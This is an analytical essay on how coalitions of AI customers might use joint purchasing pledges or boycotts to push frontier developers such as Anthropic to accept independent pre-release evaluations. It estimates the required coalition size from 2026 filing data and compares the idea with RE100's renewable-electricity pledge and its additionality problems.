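# Buyer Coalitions and Joint Purchasing Commitments as a Way to Make AI Safety Conditions Count

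## Why one customer has little influence and what a coalition can change

A buyer coalition is a group of separate customers that agree on what they will buy, or on what terms, to change what their suppliers do. Companies have formed coalitions to increase the supply of renewable electricity and to improve conditions in clothing factories, and governments and charities have pooled money to bring new vaccines to poor countries. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their customers could form a similar coalition and attach a safety condition to their purchases, meaning a requirement about how the supplier develops, tests, secures or releases a model.

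### What frontier AI companies sell, and to whom

These companies mostly sell access to models that run on their own computers or a cloud provider's. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, describes the main ways customers buy access to that company's Claude models. Individuals subscribe monthly. Software developers connect their products to the model and pay per token, a fragment of text a few characters long. Large organisations pay for employee accounts plus metered use. Some of them need not deal with Anthropic directly, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude through their clouds and consulting firms build it into their services. Public bodies buy in much the same way. According to the Open Contracting Partnership (2025), they mostly buy off-the-shelf licences for writing assistants, data analysis and document management, often through software platforms they already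 use.

Business customers on metered contracts supplied about four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. But no single customer accounted for more than a tenth of revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra's account of the company's share-listing documents, and most of its millions of customers accounted for almost none.

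### Why a buyer might want to protect people outside the contract

An ordinary AI contract protects the people who sign it. According to IAPP's *Contracting around AI*, a guide by two practising lawyers, business customers usually ask for a promise that the vendor will not train its models on their data, cover against copyright claims, and higher caps on the vendor's liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends similar terms, including audit rights over the use of customer data and prompt notice of data breaches. Some customers also ask the vendor to take steps against bias or to adopt a framework for managing risk, but nearly all these terms concern the customer's own data, property and legal exposure.

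Many of the risks that worry safety researchers fall on people other than the customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts these risks into four groups: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour by the AI system; theft of a model or of user data; and wider social effects, such as addiction to AI. If criminals steal a model and use it to attack a hospital, the hospital may have no contract with the company that trained the model.

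Economists call a cost that lands on outsiders an externality. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, regard the failure to price such costs as part of a market failure in AI, and they give a formula for how a buyer or investor values an AI project:

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

Here RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the average return the buyer expects, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return (how widely it might vary), and λ is how strongly the buyer dislikes uncertainty. E(X) includes only the buyer's private returns unless someone deliberately adds externalities.

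Suppose a retailer expects $10 million from a model, with a standard deviation of $4 million and a λ of 0.5, so it values the purchase at $8 million. The model also raises the expected cost of cyberattacks on hospitals by $3 million. A safer model would not add this cost but is worth only $7.5 million to the retailer. The retailer picks the first model, although the safer one is worth $2.5 million more when the cost to hospitals is included.

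Some buyers choose otherwise because they accept a responsibility to outsiders. *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* (Sanchez-Graells, 2025) describes a United Nations working group's May 2025 report on how states and businesses can bring their AI purchasing into line with the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. How far such a duty extends is a separate question. Buyers also have selfish reasons. A bank can suffer an attack that used a model it never bought. After an accident, a court may also find that a company was negligent in its choice of AI model, because the legal standard of care is still unsettled, as Brundage and colleagues point out. The customer cannot count on the supplier to pay, either. Sacra notes that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that catastrophic liabilities could exceed its insurance.

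As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already has a general duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But the company decides what that balance requires. A safety condition would let customers name one specific requirement and ask for proof that the company has met it.

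### What a single buyer can ask for, and what it can check

In March 2026 techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, held a half-day workshop with AI vendors, procurement staff, lawyers, risk managers, consultants and policy specialists. *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), techUK's summary of the findings, reports that buyers rarely ask for a model card, the developer's published description of a model's intended uses and test results. Most procurement staff do not yet know how to interpret one. The summary also reports that vendors mostly disclose too little, and that buyers lack either the leverage or the technical knowledge to demand more. Vendors also switch on AI features in products a customer has already bought, sometimes without the customer's knowledge.

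techUK's summary draws on a workshop, not a survey, and gives no figures for how often any of this happens. Still, a trade association for technology suppliers has little reason to exaggerate vendors' failings, and other accounts agree with it. IAPP reports that AI developers offer standard terms to individuals and small firms, an enterprise version to larger ones, and individually negotiated deals only to the largest customers, usually for a higher price. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* observes that vendors set the terms on risk and data ownership, often in their own favour. In the public sector, *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes purchasers who often cannot evaluate a system or negotiate effectively with a large technology firm, while the vendor invokes trade secrecy. Official guidance has not solved these problems, at least for British local authorities.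 The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, reviewed 16 documents on buying AI and found no clear or comprehensive account of how to do it in the public interest, according to Capsticks' *Procurement in AI* (2025).

A customer who leaves an AI supplier over safety has few others to try, and the next one may have the same practices. Investment Executive's *As AI takes off regulators struggle to keep up* quotes the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, warning that banks and other financial firms depend on a few suppliers. Switching is easier when the reason is commercial and a comparable product is available. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. If a customer leaves without saying why, the supplier sees only a fall in usage, which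 could as easily be about price.

Knowledge is the harder of the two problems. A buyer with excellent engineers can test the product it has bought, but a safety condition may concern how the company trained the model, how well it guards the model against theft, or what its own staff found before release. Brundage and colleagues argue that public information is rarely detailed enough to give real assurance on these points. Sanchez-Graells, in *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?*, adds that if the AI industry develops the standards and metrics, an outside audit may put the buyer at a disadvantage from the start.

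Members of a coalition can split the cost of hiring experts, whom they still need if none of them can interpret a model card. A good evaluation stays just as useful when more buyers read it.

### From large buyers to groups of buyers

Tomei and colleagues name procurement as one of four market mechanisms that could help govern AI, alongside insurance, auditing and investor due diligence. They argue that purchasing standards shape demand and therefore what suppliers build. The American military, which they describe as the world's largest single customer, imposes safety, performance and reporting requirements on its contractors. Walmart and Apple influence their suppliers' labour conditions and environmental practices. NASA's strict requirements during the Apollo programme pushed its contractors towards more reliable technology.

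All of these buyers were powerful on their own, and none of the examples shows a customer changing how a company trains or tests an AI model. The paper also says that market forces alone may not protect society and that heavy compliance costs can keep smaller suppliers out. It does show that suppliers adapt when a customer is too big to lose. Whether a group of mid-sized customers can become equally hard to lose depends a good deal on what its members promise.

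### Four forms of coalition

The least binding form of joint commitment is a public pledge to buy one kind of product. Members of RE100, for instance, pledge to buy only renewable electricity. A member gives up cheaper alternatives and risks embarrassment if it falls short, but in practice it can usually change its mind. The pledge is a sign of future demand, which may help a supplier justify an investment, but it gives the supplier no contract to enforce. A supplier that ignores the pledge loses the members' business only if they keep their word.

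A binding promise to pay is much more demanding. In an advance market commitment, buyers promise to buy a product at a stated price, or to top up its price, if someone develops it to a set specification. They cannot back out, and they must pay if the product arrives. The supplier gains an assured sale if it succeeds but bears the cost if development fails. A supplier that declines to take part loses nothing it already has. This kind of commitment suits products that do not yet exist. For example, Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits and judge the top two not yet feasible. A coalition could promise to pay extra for the first model audited at one of those two levels.

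Buyers can also adopt a supplier code and appoint an organisation to check whether suppliers meet it. The Fair Labor Association does this for factories, mainly in the clothing industry. Members help pay for the monitoring and accept limits on how they deal with suppliers that fail. The supplier has to admit inspectors and correct the problems they find. In return, it may face one inspection instead of a dozen, and it gets a credential it can show other customers. The credential matters because, as Brundage and colleagues explain, a careless AI developer can make much the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost, and buyers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to pay for the care.

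Finally, members can refuse to buy until the supplier meets their terms, which competition lawyers call a group boycott. Members' staff then lose a tool they rely on, and their engineers have to rebuild software around another model. The supplier loses revenue at once and regains it only by agreeing to the terms. But contracts can weaken the threat. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been trying to move business customers onto multi-year agreements they cannot cancel, which offer cheaper tokens in exchange for a minimum spend. A customer on such an agreement would owe the minimum even if it stopped using the model.

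### Ten companies and one condition

Suppose ten large companies in different industries, all heavy users of AI, jointly announce that from a fixed date they will buy only models that an independent evaluator with access to internal data has examined before release. This coalition combines several of the forms above. It makes a public pledge, relies on a monitor, and refuses to buy from anyone who does not comply. It does not promise any supplier money.

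"Independent" means that the evaluator has no stake in the result. "Internal data" would include training records, the company's own test results and interviews with staff. Evaluation before release gives the developer time to fix faults before the public encounters them. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then addressed. The condition is modest. It requires an examination but sets no pass mark, so a model could do badly and still qualify, and it does not cover models that the developer uses only inside the company.

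Let *c* be what the examination costs the supplier, including delay and the exposure of confidential information, less any benefit from finding faults early. Let *p* be the supplier's profit from each coalition member, and *n* the number of members. Leaving aside any new customers who might replace the members, the supplier does better to comply when *n·p* is greater than *c*. If *c* is $30 million and *p* is $5 million, one customer puts only $5 million at risk, so the supplier can refuse. Seven customers put $35 million at risk, which is more than the examination costs. The cost stays at $30 million however many customers join, because one examination satisfies them all.

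Because seven of the ten members are enough, each has a reason to free-ride by leaving the others to withdraw their purchases. If four do so, the coalition fails. Verification is also weak, because the evaluator depends on access that the AI company grants and can narrow. Buyers outside the coalition may purchase more, which would partly offset the members' withdrawal, an effect known as leakage. Competition law may also forbid companies to agree on how they will deal with a supplier, even when their aim is public safety.

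## How large a coalition would have to be to matter to an AI company

The ten companies in the example above could outweigh the cost of an examination partly because the supplier had nobody to replace them. A real supplier can often sell to someone else instead. If it cares only about profit, it accepts a condition costing C when

C < m × s × R × (1 − r)

R is the supplier's revenue over the period when the members would stay away, and s is the members' share of it. The margin, m, is the profit the supplier would lose on each dollar of their spending, after subtracting what it saves by not serving them. The replacement rate, r, is the share of the lost sales that the supplier can make to other customers. Suppose members spend $100 million, the margin is 80%, and the supplier can replace half the sales. Refusing the members' conditions would then cost the supplier $40 million, so it would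 accept an examination that costs it $30 million but not a delay that costs it $50 million.

Since s × R is what the members spend, a coalition's leverage depends on its total spending rather than its market share. Share still matters in practice because the more demanding conditions cost a large supplier more. Delaying a new model by a month costs a company with $60 billion of sales far more than one with $6 billion.

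### Anthropic's customers in 2026

Anthropic's share-listing documents contain most of the numbers needed. Its revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.555 billion in the second, according to Sacra. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, for a total of $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue in that period. The average large customer therefore spent about $2.2 million, or 0.006% of Anthropic's revenue, and a thousand of them would make up about 6%.

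Most large customers are well below that average. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that more than 1,900 customers spent over $1 million and about 250 spent over $10 million. That leaves about 10,000 who spent less than $1 million each. The five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of the year, or $8.3 billion. Counting the other 245 at a minimum of $10 million each, the top 250 accounted for at least 30% of twelve-month revenue. They cannot have accounted for much more than two-thirds, because the smaller accounts supplied the rest. An organiser would do better to recruit one company from the top 250 than ten from the bottom 10,000.

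The margin is harder to establish. According to Kahn, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers, which implies a margin of about 85%. This may be too high. Cape Fear Advisors notes in *Anthropic, First Read* (2026) that Anthropic books cloud-marketplace sales gross, so its revenue can include money that the cloud companies keep. Anthropic also spent $5 billion in the third quarter on expensive short-term computing capacity, some of which it could give up if customers left.

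The table shows how much profit Anthropic would lose in one quarter by refusing, assuming third-quarter revenue and an 85% margin. If the actual margin were 50%, every dollar figure would be about 40% lower.

| Coalition | Share of revenue | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 average large customers | 0.06% | $9 million | $4.5 million | $0.9 million |
| 100 average large customers | 0.6% | $90 million | $45 million | $9 million |
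| 1,000 average large customers | 6% | $900 million | $450 million | $90 million |
| Customers with a quarter of revenue | 25% | $3.6 billion | $1.8 billion | $360 million |

The replacement rate changes the result as much as a tenfold change in membership does, and it may be high now. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how demand for Claude surprised Anthropic this year and sent it looking for more computing capacity. A company short of capacity can give the capacity that members stop using to customers who are waiting.

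A quarter of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $4.2 billion. Losing it would erase about four-fifths of the $5.4 billion in revenue growth from the second quarter. Anthropic would still have sold more than in the second quarter, but the new sales don't count as replacing the lost ones, because most of them would have come anyway.

Investors might react more strongly than the lost profit suggests. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) puts the company's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Sacra estimates annualised revenue of $80 billion at the end of October, so even the lower valuation is about 19 times that. If that ratio held, a lasting loss of $1 billion a year in sales would reduce the company's value by about $19 billion. But outside shareholders would not decide how to respond, because Anthropic's *Amendment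 No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company owned by the founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

A coalition also could not force Anthropic to agree by depriving it of cash. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It also owed $69.8 billion over the following twelve months, mostly for computing, so a fall in sales would hurt. But it could refuse for a long time if it thought the condition was worse than losing the sales.

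### What different conditions might cost

A coalition could feasibly match the $30 million cost of the examination in the earlier example. About 67 average large customers would have to stay away for one quarter if the replacement rate were 0.5, and about 335 if it were 0.9.

Stricter enforcement of Anthropic's own rules would cost much more. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimates customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If a coalition demanded that Anthropic cut off all of these customers, Anthropic would have to choose between losing them and losing the coalition's members. If it earns the same margin on both groups and can replace both equally well, m, R and r cancel out. The coalition then needs only to supply more revenue than the rule-breakers do, which would take roughly 800 to 1,100 average large customers.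 The true number may be lower, since some rule-breakers would start complying and keep paying.

A delayed release is different because it frees no capacity for the supplier to sell. Suppose a delay costs Anthropic a tenth of one quarter's profit on its sales. For a one-quarter boycott to cost it as much, members would have to account for 10% of its revenue when r, the share of lost business it replaces, is 0. They would need 20% when r is 0.5 and 100% when r is 0.9. A year-long boycott would divide these shares by four, but it would also give Anthropic longer to find new customers.

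The cost to a company also depends on what its rivals have to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company even if its rivals don't, but will take costlier steps to pace AI development only if the whole industry does. A coalition that asked Anthropic for embedded evaluators would therefore probably succeed but change little. A coalition that wanted a costlier step would do better to demand it from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the same time, because one of Anthropic's fears is falling behind the other two.

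### Who the largest customers are

The quickest way to a large share would be to recruit the five biggest customers. Anthropic does not name them. McEachran reports that two customers each supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025. Some investors guess that these were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Both products help programmers write code and let them choose models from several companies. Cursor also has its own model, which it built on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

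If the guess is right, these customers could move a great deal of spending quickly. It is less certain that they would do so for safety, because they would be withdrawing a model that their own users had chosen. They also compete with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, so they might support a condition mainly because it slowed a competitor. Anthropic now depends less on its biggest accounts than it did. By the third quarter of 2026, customers outside the top five supplied 79% of revenue.

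Anthropic must count the businesses that buy through a cloud company as its customers, not the cloud company itself. McEachran reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the main resellers, so at least one of them must have accounted for about 16% of revenue or more, yet no customer exceeded 10%.

A cloud company that stopped selling Claude would put great pressure on Anthropic, but it has strong reasons not to. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. Google also owns shares in Anthropic, and stopping sales would reduce their value. Because Google sells a competing model, Gemini, other customers might suspect its motives if it joined a coalition. An organiser should probably leave the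 cloud companies out and approach the businesses that buy Claude through them. Those businesses may find it easier to stop using Claude than direct customers do, because a cloud such as Google's offers Claude and its rivals on the same platform.

Anthropic is itself a customer that SpaceX can hardly afford to lose. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, more than the American government did, and can leave from 2027. To matter as much to Anthropic, a coalition would need to include all five of its largest customers and many more.

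### Whether members would really leave

The supplier also has to believe that members will leave if it refuses their conditions. A member's threat to leave is credible only if, after a refusal, it would lose less by leaving than by staying. Leaving would mean new software work, weaker results and any minimum payment the member still owes. Staying could damage its reputation, trigger a penalty under the pledge, or give up the chance that its departure would change the supplier's mind.

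Suppose a company spends $2.2 million a year on Claude. If moving would cost it $400,000 and breaking its pledge would cost only $100,000, it will stay, and Anthropic can probably work this out. If such companies account for half of the coalition's spending, Anthropic will treat s as half of what the coalition claims.

L is smaller here than it would be in many industries. About four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based sales, which can shrink without anyone cancelling a contract. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, or about eleven weeks of sales at the third-quarter rate. That figure had risen by 28% since June, while quarterly sales had risen by 47%. Customers' commitments therefore fell slightly relative to their spending, even though Anthropic has been offering discounts for multi-year agreements.

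Sacra reports that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new releases change which model is better. Mowshowitz thinks companies moved work this way in the third quarter, when users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. But QbitAI points out that replacing a supplier entirely brings migration costs, so coalition members might credibly threaten to move half their work but not all of it.

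Anthropic already makes concessions to keep customers. According to Nolan, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Nolan suggests that these may be a response to competitors' price cuts. The net cost was probably smaller, since lower prices can also increase usage. Still, a safety condition that cost Anthropic a few hundred million dollars a quarter would cost no more than the company already gives up on price.

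The same readiness to switch could undermine a safety pledge. VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* describes research finding that businesses put performance before price and upgrade to the newest models within weeks. A coalition would ask them to turn down the best model available whenever its developer had not met the condition. Members who left a developer in March might want to return in May, after a new release. If no leading company met the condition, members would have to do without frontier models, and few people would believe they would do that. The threat is much stronger once one good supplier has agreed to the condition, because members can then move their business there.

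Members could also threaten something milder: to stop increasing their spending. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that the same customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, so much of the company's growth comes from existing customers. Suppose members account for a quarter of Anthropic's revenue and would otherwise raise their spending by 47% next quarter, the rate at which its sales grew last quarter. Freezing their spending would withhold about $2 billion. Anthropic would have more reason to believe this threat because members wouldn't have to rebuild working software to carry it out. The threat will weaken if growth slows, as the company expects.

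### OpenAI's different mix of customers

At the start of 2026, consumers supplied about 60% of OpenAI's revenue and businesses 40%, but by August the proportions had reversed, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI IPO前夕* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. Sina's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026) reports that in November the company's president, Greg Brockman, also said businesses supplied more than half of revenue.

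Huxiu reports that OpenAI has annualised revenue of more than $40 billion and 2 million business customers. If businesses supply 60% of that revenue, they each spend about $12,000 a year on average. A coalition with a quarter of all business spending would then account for about 15% of OpenAI's revenue. At Anthropic, a quarter of usage-based spending alone comes to about 20% of revenue. Individual subscribers could cancel too, but they have no purchasing departments to agree on terms, and a coalition of companies cannot speak for them.

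OpenAI is therefore less exposed to a business coalition than Anthropic is, although its exposure has grown over the year. It is harder to estimate how many companies such a coalition would need, because OpenAI filed its own listing documents confidentially in June and outsiders cannot yet check whether a handful of customers supply a large part of its business revenue.

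## RE100: companies that pledge to buy only renewable electricity

RE100 is a coalition of more than 400 companies that have publicly pledged to use only renewable electricity. Together they use more electricity than Germany. RE100 relies on its members to keep their pledges, and it uses their combined demand to lobby governments.

### How a company joins and reports

Climate Group, a British charity, set up RE100 in 2014 with CDP, which collects environmental data from companies. RE100 normally requires members to use at least 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity a year. Smaller companies can join if they have a well-known brand or are important in a country where RE100 wants more influence. Businesses that deal only in fossil fuels, air travel, munitions, gambling or tobacco cannot join, and nor can most power companies. A parent company normally has to sign up its whole group, so it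 can't enrol only its greenest subsidiary. 環境省's *RE100について* (2026), a guide from Japan's environment ministry, gives a lower threshold of 50 GWh for Japanese companies and an annual fee of $6,750 or $18,000, depending on membership class.

Each new member announces a date by which it will reach 100% renewable electricity. The latest date allowed is normally 2040, with interim targets of 70% by 2030 and 90% by 2035. RE100 may allow companies with headquarters in Asia, Africa or South America until 2050.

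Every year the member reports through CDP's questionnaire. It states how much electricity it used in each country, how much of this was renewable, how it bought the renewable part and when the power plants opened. CDP then checks the answers against RE100's technical criteria. Wind, solar and geothermal power count, as do hydropower and biomass from sustainable sources, but nuclear power does not. The reporting guidance of RE100 calculates progress as

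progress = (renewable electricity bought + renewable electricity self-generated) ÷ (all electricity bought + all electricity self-generated)

A member has to buy its renewable electricity in the same market where it uses the power. Suppose a company uses 60 GWh in France and 40 GWh in South Korea, and buys certificates for 100 GWh of French wind power. RE100 would count 60% of its electricity as renewable, because the surplus French certificates can't cover its use in South Korea.

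RE100 publishes the results in a table that gives each member's target year, the percentage that RE100 recognises and the reasons it rejected any claims (RE100, 2026). Earlier tables also showed the percentage that each member claimed, but RE100 no longer publishes that figure.

A member that misses its target pays no penalty. In its technical FAQ, RE100 (2025) says that if a country has no renewable electricity for sale, the failure is the market's, not the company's. RE100 can ask a company to withdraw if it no longer meets the membership requirements, but it seems slow to do so. According to the ministry's guide, Co-op Sapporo, a Japanese retailer, filed no report for three years in a row but was still a member in February 2026.

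### Growth and record

According to RE100's 2024 disclosure report (RE100, 2025), the 405 members that supplied data used 545 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, or about 2% of the world's generation. Membership has since levelled off, with 444 companies in March 2025 and 443 a year later. The data are also slow to appear, and most of the figures in the May 2025 report are for 2023. RE100 planned to publish the next progress table in early 2026, but in June its *Our publications* page still listed no newer disclosure report.

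Members reported that 32% of their electricity was renewable in 2016, 50% in 2022 and 53% in the 2024 report. RE100 recognised only 42% in that last report, mostly because of missing data. Eight companies, including Alphabet and Microsoft, did not say how much electricity they used in each country, so RE100 could not recognise any of their claims. Of the 78 companies that reported reaching 100%, RE100 recognised the claims of 32. Those 32 used 4 TWh of the 96 TWh that the 78 companies used each year.

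The renewable share of members' electricity rose quickly in several Asian countries between the 2023 and 2024 reports. It went from 25% to 36% in Japan, from 50% to 59% in China, from 23% to 39% in India and from 30% to 58% in Vietnam. Buying renewable power is harder in South Korea. About 38% of the members that operate there reported obstacles, and only 4% bought all their electricity there from renewable sources.

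New members can push these averages up or down without anyone changing what they buy. The 305 companies that appear in all three reports from 2022 to 2024 provide a better test. Their electricity use grew by about 12% over the period. By their own account, their renewable share rose from 48% to 58%, which means they used about 10% less non-renewable electricity. But the share that RE100 recognised rose only from 41% to 44%, so the electricity they could not show to be renewable increased by about 6%. Mergers and sales of subsidiaries affected at least 88 of these companies, so neither figure is exact.

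### Certificates and long-term contracts

An energy certificate is a tradable record that one megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity came from a renewable source. A wind farm can sell its electricity to the grid and the certificate to somebody else. A company that buys only the certificate keeps using the same power but can now describe it as renewable.

A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract with a particular generator. The generator gets a predictable income, which helps it borrow to build. In a virtual agreement, the electricity goes to the grid. The company and the generator settle the difference between the market price and the agreed price, and the company usually receives the certificates.

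Members can also sign up for a renewable tariff or similar contract with an ordinary electricity supplier. The table shows how members obtained their renewable power, according to RE100's disclosure reports. The rest came mostly from their own plants and from renewable power that the grid delivers by default.

| Source of renewable power | 2022 report | 2023 report | 2024 report |
|---|---|---|---|
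| Certificates bought separately | 39% | 41% | 39% |
| Power purchase agreements | 35% | 31% | 27% |
| Contracts with electricity suppliers | 19% | 24% | 29% |

The volume of power bought under purchase agreements rose slightly, but its share fell. RE100 attributes the falling share partly to its growth in Asian countries where companies can rarely get such agreements. But the 305 long-standing members also bought very little additional power through these agreements.

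Membership can lead companies to sign binding contracts together. Akzo Nobel, DSM, Google and Philips formed a buying group and signed long-term agreements with two Dutch wind projects with a combined capacity of more than 140 megawatts. The Japanese ministry presents the partnership as having grown out of contacts made through RE100.

### Whether the purchases add renewable power

Critics of certificates question their additionality, meaning whether buying them causes any renewable generation that would not have happened anyway. If the owner of a dam that opened in 1985 and generates 100 GWh a year sells its certificates for $1 per MWh, the owner earns an extra $100,000 a year, but the dam would have run without it. The buyer can report a higher renewable share even though the grid has not changed. A new wind farm may not need the money either, since an extra $1 per MWh will seldom decide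 whether it gets built if its electricity already sells for $40.

Gillenwater, Lu and Fischlein (2014) found in *Additionality of wind energy investments in the U.S. voluntary green power market* that voluntary certificate sales had a negligible influence on whether investors built American wind farms. In *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, Bjørn and colleagues (2022) examined what this could mean for the climate claims of companies with emissions targets in line with the Paris Agreement. Once they removed the reductions that depended on certificates, the companies' combined emissions from purchased electricity no longer fell fast enough between 2015 and 2019 to match the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. If the trend continued, 42% of the companies' promised reductions would not be real.

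The 42% figure depends on the assumption that certificates have no effect, which Bjørn and colleagues took from earlier research and did not test. Certificates could matter more where they are scarce and expensive. But a defender of RE100 would need to show that this is true of the certificates its members buy, and RE100's disclosure report does not give their prices.

RE100 accepts part of the criticism. It refuses to count nuclear power partly because it thinks voluntary purchases are unlikely to get new reactors built. In 2022 it consulted on a similar restriction for old renewable plants (RE100, 2022), and it now generally counts purchased power only from plants that opened or had a major renewal within the past 15 years. A member can still meet up to 15% of its electricity use from older plants. The age limit also exempts contracts that began before 2024 and long-term purchases by a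 plant's original customer.

Members seem to be buying from newer plants. Plants less than 15 years old supplied 63% of purchases in the 2024 report, up from 53% a year earlier, and RE100 thinks the coming limit on plant age was the likely reason. More complete reporting could explain some of the increase, though, because members gave plant opening dates for 73% of their purchases, up from 52%.

Age is only a rough guide to additionality. A wind farm that has run profitably for 14 years doesn't need a certificate buyer, and neither does one that has run profitably for 16. If RE100 members stop buying certificates from old dams, the dams' owners can sell those certificates to companies outside RE100.

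### Credit for changes in government policy

RE100 describes policy change as its main purpose. If it has persuaded governments to build more renewable power or make it easier to buy, that could matter more than any member's certificates. RE100's *Unlocking corporate leadership on renewables* (2026) claims that the group influenced more than five policies, targets and tariffs in 2025. The two most prominent cases are in China and South Korea.

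China introduced its Green Electricity Certificates in 2017. RE100 objected that a project could sell both a certificate and a carbon credit for the same electricity, and that the certificates never expired. It spent years discussing these problems with an institute linked to the Chinese government. In May 2025 the two organisations announced that the certificates now met RE100's criteria.

The joint announcement came after the reform, which China's energy authority announced in 2023 and carried out in 2024, according to RE100's own FAQ. The institute's willingness to sign the announcement suggests that the discussions had some influence. RE100 goes further and says that the authority based its changes on the RE100 criteria, but it quotes no Chinese official saying so. The reform made certificates more trustworthy but did not necessarily add any power plants. China was already building renewable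 plants very quickly, and by mid-2024 it had passed its 2030 target for renewable capacity.

In South Korea, President Lee Jae-myung mentioned RE100 in his inaugural address in June 2025. By the end of the year, the government had made it a priority to reach 100 gigawatts of renewable capacity by 2030. It also removed the minimum size for power purchase agreements on a company's own site, as RE100 had recommended. RE100 says its members' demand and its policy work "have translated into" the 100-gigawatt target.

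The speech is better evidence than RE100's own account because a president has no need to please a British charity. It shows that Korean politicians care whether their exporters can meet RE100's standard, but not how much lower the target would have been without RE100. Lee's government came to office promising to expand renewable energy, and RE100 does not try to separate its own influence from that of voters, Korean campaigners or the cost of imported fuel.

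### Matching purchases hour by hour

RE100 members generally match their purchases to their electricity use over a year. A company that uses 10 MWh during the day and 10 MWh at night can claim 100% renewable electricity by buying certificates for 20 MWh of solar power, even though the solar plant produced nothing after dark. If the company had to match each hour separately, it could claim only 50%.

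Xu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *System-level impacts of voluntary carbon-free electricity procurement strategies*, using a model of how American grids would develop. Annual matching did little to reduce long-run emissions, because the plants that companies paid for largely displaced others that investors would have built anyway. Hourly matching reduced emissions more but cost more, because buyers had to pay for storage or plants that run when solar and wind power are scarce.

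RE100 has started to collect information on hourly matching but does not require members to do it. From 2026, members report whether they match their purchases by the hour, week, month or year, and those that match hourly can earn extra credit in the progress table. RE100 decided not to propose changes to its own criteria in 2026 while GHG Protocol was revising the emissions accounting rules that most companies use. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Technical Working Group Meeting* (2025) put time-matching requirements on the agenda, along with exemptions based on how much electricity a company uses. RE100 does not expect the revised standard before 2027.

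Climate Group also runs a coalition for companies that want carbon-free electricity around the clock. According to Argus Media, it accepts nuclear power, which can run at night. Climate Group has kept a 15-year limit in the new coalition's criteria.

### How far an AI coalition could copy RE100

A factory runs equally well on electricity from a wind farm or a coal plant, so RE100 members can keep their pledge without accepting a worse product. Members of an AI coalition would sometimes have to accept one.

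Meters and certificate registries make RE100's pledge fairly easy to check. A coalition of AI buyers could similarly count how many models an independent evaluator had examined before release. Judging whether the evaluator had seen enough of the developer's internal data would be much harder, but if the coalition only counted examinations, developers would have a reason to choose undemanding ones.

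AI spending can be divided at least as easily as electricity. Members could promise to spend 70% of their AI budgets on qualifying models by one date and 100% by another, and the coalition could publish each member's progress. But safety work often can't be divided. RE100 had 14 members in March 2015, and any one of them could have helped finance a wind farm without waiting for the rest. In the earlier example of a $30 million examination, the first six customers would achieve nothing without a seventh. An AI coalition would need enough members before its deadline, and the supplier would have little reason to trust a pledge without penalties.

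Certificates would be a poor thing for AI buyers to copy. With them, a company could keep using an unexamined model if it bought a certificate from the developer of an examined one, but that would not offset the risk that criminals could steal and misuse the unexamined model. Certificates can make sense for electricity because carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a new wind farm in one place can offset a coal plant in another.

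An AI coalition could also have an additionality problem without any certificates, for instance if it took credit for the embedded evaluators that Anthropic already seems willing to accept. It could partly address this by counting only conditions that no leading developer already met when the coalition announced them. Like RE100's age limit, this rule would be crude, since a developer might have been about to make the change anyway, but it would rule out the easiest false successes.

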